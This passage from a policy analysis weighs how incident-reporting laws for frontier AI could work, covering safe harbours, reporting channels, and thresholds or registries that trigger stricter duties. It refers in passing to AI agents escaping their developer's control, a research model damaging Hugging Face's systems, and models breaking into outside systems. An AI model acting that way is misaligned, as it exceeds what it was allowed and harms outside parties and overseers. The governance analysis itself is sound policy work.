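A safe harbour gives more protection by limiting the penalties or lawsuits a company faces over what it reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal from the policy research institute IAPS, pairs liability protection with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours first. LawAI suggests a gentler version for Europe, in which the AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and focus on monitoring rather than fining them.

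The objection to a safe harbour is that a careless company could cause harm, file a report and escape the consequences. A broad safe harbour could leave a victim like Hugging Face with no compensation, even though it did nothing to cause the attack on its systems. It could also weaken public enforcement. California's lawsuit relies partly on OpenAI's alleged admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If OpenAI had first disclosed this in protected incident reports, the state might not have been able to use it.

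A narrower rule would protect the report but not the conduct it describes. A plaintiff could not use the filing in court but could still prove the same facts from server logs or witnesses. Companies that reported late, lied or acted recklessly would lose the protection. The parties could still dispute what "recklessly" means, and some companies would still withhold information. The case for a safe harbour is strongest for near misses, where there is no victim to compensate, and weakest for serious harm, where a legal duty and a large fine can do more to make companies report. Wei and Heim note that compulsory reporting has had some success without immunity. When states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average.

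### Who receives the report

A company may be more open with an agency that cannot punish it, which is why NASA runs aviation's confidential reporting system. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want to hear about incidents that make its own work look bad. But when the US railway regulator set up a similar voluntary programme, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. AI developers may be similarly reluctant, because they compete fiercely and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

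Cal OES cannot regulate models, but this has not made companies' reports much more candid because the Attorney General can see them too. California could send reports of near misses to an office that only studies them and reports of serious incidents to one that can act on them.

The reports also have to reach others who face the same danger. LawAI notes that SB 53 lets the state share incident reports with the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not with other developers that have the same weakness. The law does not authorise the state to share the internal-use summaries. LawAI would also let the state send confidential alerts to developers, exchange reports with other states under equivalent secrecy rules, and publish anonymised findings during the year as well as in the annual summary.

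Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information with one another about security flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found that it was unclear how they use the agreement. A private exchange can warn another company quickly, but it does not inform legislators.

The federal government is building another reporting channel. In October a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. Federal agencies have more expertise in national security than a state emergency office does, so some reports should go to them. But adding a channel could fragment reporting. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cybersecurity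 incidents, which are spread over 22 agencies and sometimes duplicate one another. As an alternative, they point to the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which receives reports of many kinds of accident and passes each to the right agency.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports. The public will need an easy way to report problems. In a European poll of people who had a problem with a product, 81 percent told the shop or service provider and only 10 percent told a government agency. AI companies will probably receive most complaints from users, so a law could require them to pass on the serious ones.

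### Making someone decide

Legislators can receive excellent reports and still ask for another year of data. A reporting law can connect the reports to a decision in at least four ways.

The simplest way is to let an agency update the law's definitions. LawAI wants Cal OES to be able to add categories of reportable incident by regulation, so it could respond to an unexpected event without waiting for the Legislature. An agency might never use the power, especially if more reports would mean more work for the same staff. In some laws, an agency can use such a power to require less reporting, as NHTSA did in 2025 when it relaxed its crash-reporting order. LawAI's proposal avoids this by allowing Cal OES only to add categories. The Legislature would still have to decide how to act on the information the agency chose to collect.

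A scheduled review sets a date for considering the evidence. California's September order set a deadline for recommendations, and it worked, but the officials answered to the governor who had set it. A legislature has more trouble setting a deadline for itself, because it can require a department to write a report but cannot force future legislators to vote on it. The department could also recommend further study. A review would be harder to ignore if the law listed the questions it had to cover, such as which known incidents fell outside the definition and whether officials had learned of them from the news.

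A sunset clause forces a vote, because the law expires unless the legislature renews it. But companies that disliked the law would only have to block one bill to end the reporting, and the state would lose its records just as they became long enough to show a trend. Or renewal might become routine, with legislators extending the law every few years without reading any reports. A sunset makes more sense for a provision that favours companies. If a safe harbour expired after three years, its supporters would have to show that it had produced more candid reports.

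The strongest device is a threshold, set in advance, that automatically triggers stricter duties. The threshold can be a date, as in the July 2025 version of SB 53, which would have required yearly audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the delay would give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. A company cannot manipulate a date, and the delay leaves legislators time to cancel the duty if the reports are reassuring. But a date triggers the duty whether or not the evidence supports it, and legislators can remove the duty under pressure, as they did with the 2030 audits.

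A threshold can instead be based on incidents. For example, a law could require independent audits of any developer whose models had broken into outside systems three times in a year. Legislators would agree on the response before they knew which company it would affect, and nobody could delay the decision by asking for more data.

However, companies would have a strong reason to cheat. Suppose a third report would trigger audits and related safeguards costing a developer $20 million, and a hidden incident had a 10 percent chance of being discovered. With a maximum fine of $1 million, hiding the third incident would cost the developer at most $100,000 on average. The fine would have to exceed $200 million for reporting to cost less. A developer could also classify three break-ins as one incident, or stop looking for incidents after the second.

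Counting reports could also punish the wrong company. If two developers each had ten break-ins, and one detected nine while the other detected two, only the more careful one would face audits. Legislators could reduce both problems by counting incidents that victims, auditors or government investigators had confirmed, or by applying the stricter duties to every large developer once the industry's total reached a set number. An industry-wide total would still give each company a reason not to report its own incidents, and careful companies would face stricter duties because of other companies' failures.

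The stricter duties may never apply if the incident threshold is too high, and may lose public support if it is so low that trivial events trigger them. A threshold based on past incidents also doesn't help if the first serious incident is a catastrophe. Legislators could use safety test results instead, but companies would then have a reason to test less thoroughly or to interpret borderline results in their own favour.

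A law can give the government a standing power to act on what developers disclose, which avoids the need to choose a numerical threshold for action. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a registration system that Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly first proposed in 2023. Developers would confidentially tell a national registry how they had trained their most advanced models, what tests they had run and what they knew about the risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard to register, and the registry's staff would build the government's own expertise. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it. If one developer's disclosures revealed a danger that others had not tested for, the government could suspend registrations and quickly halt use of the models.

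Officials would still have to be willing to suspend a valuable product, whereas a fixed threshold would give them no discretion. Checks by customers would also miss models that a developer uses only internally. They would not have stopped the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never sold it.
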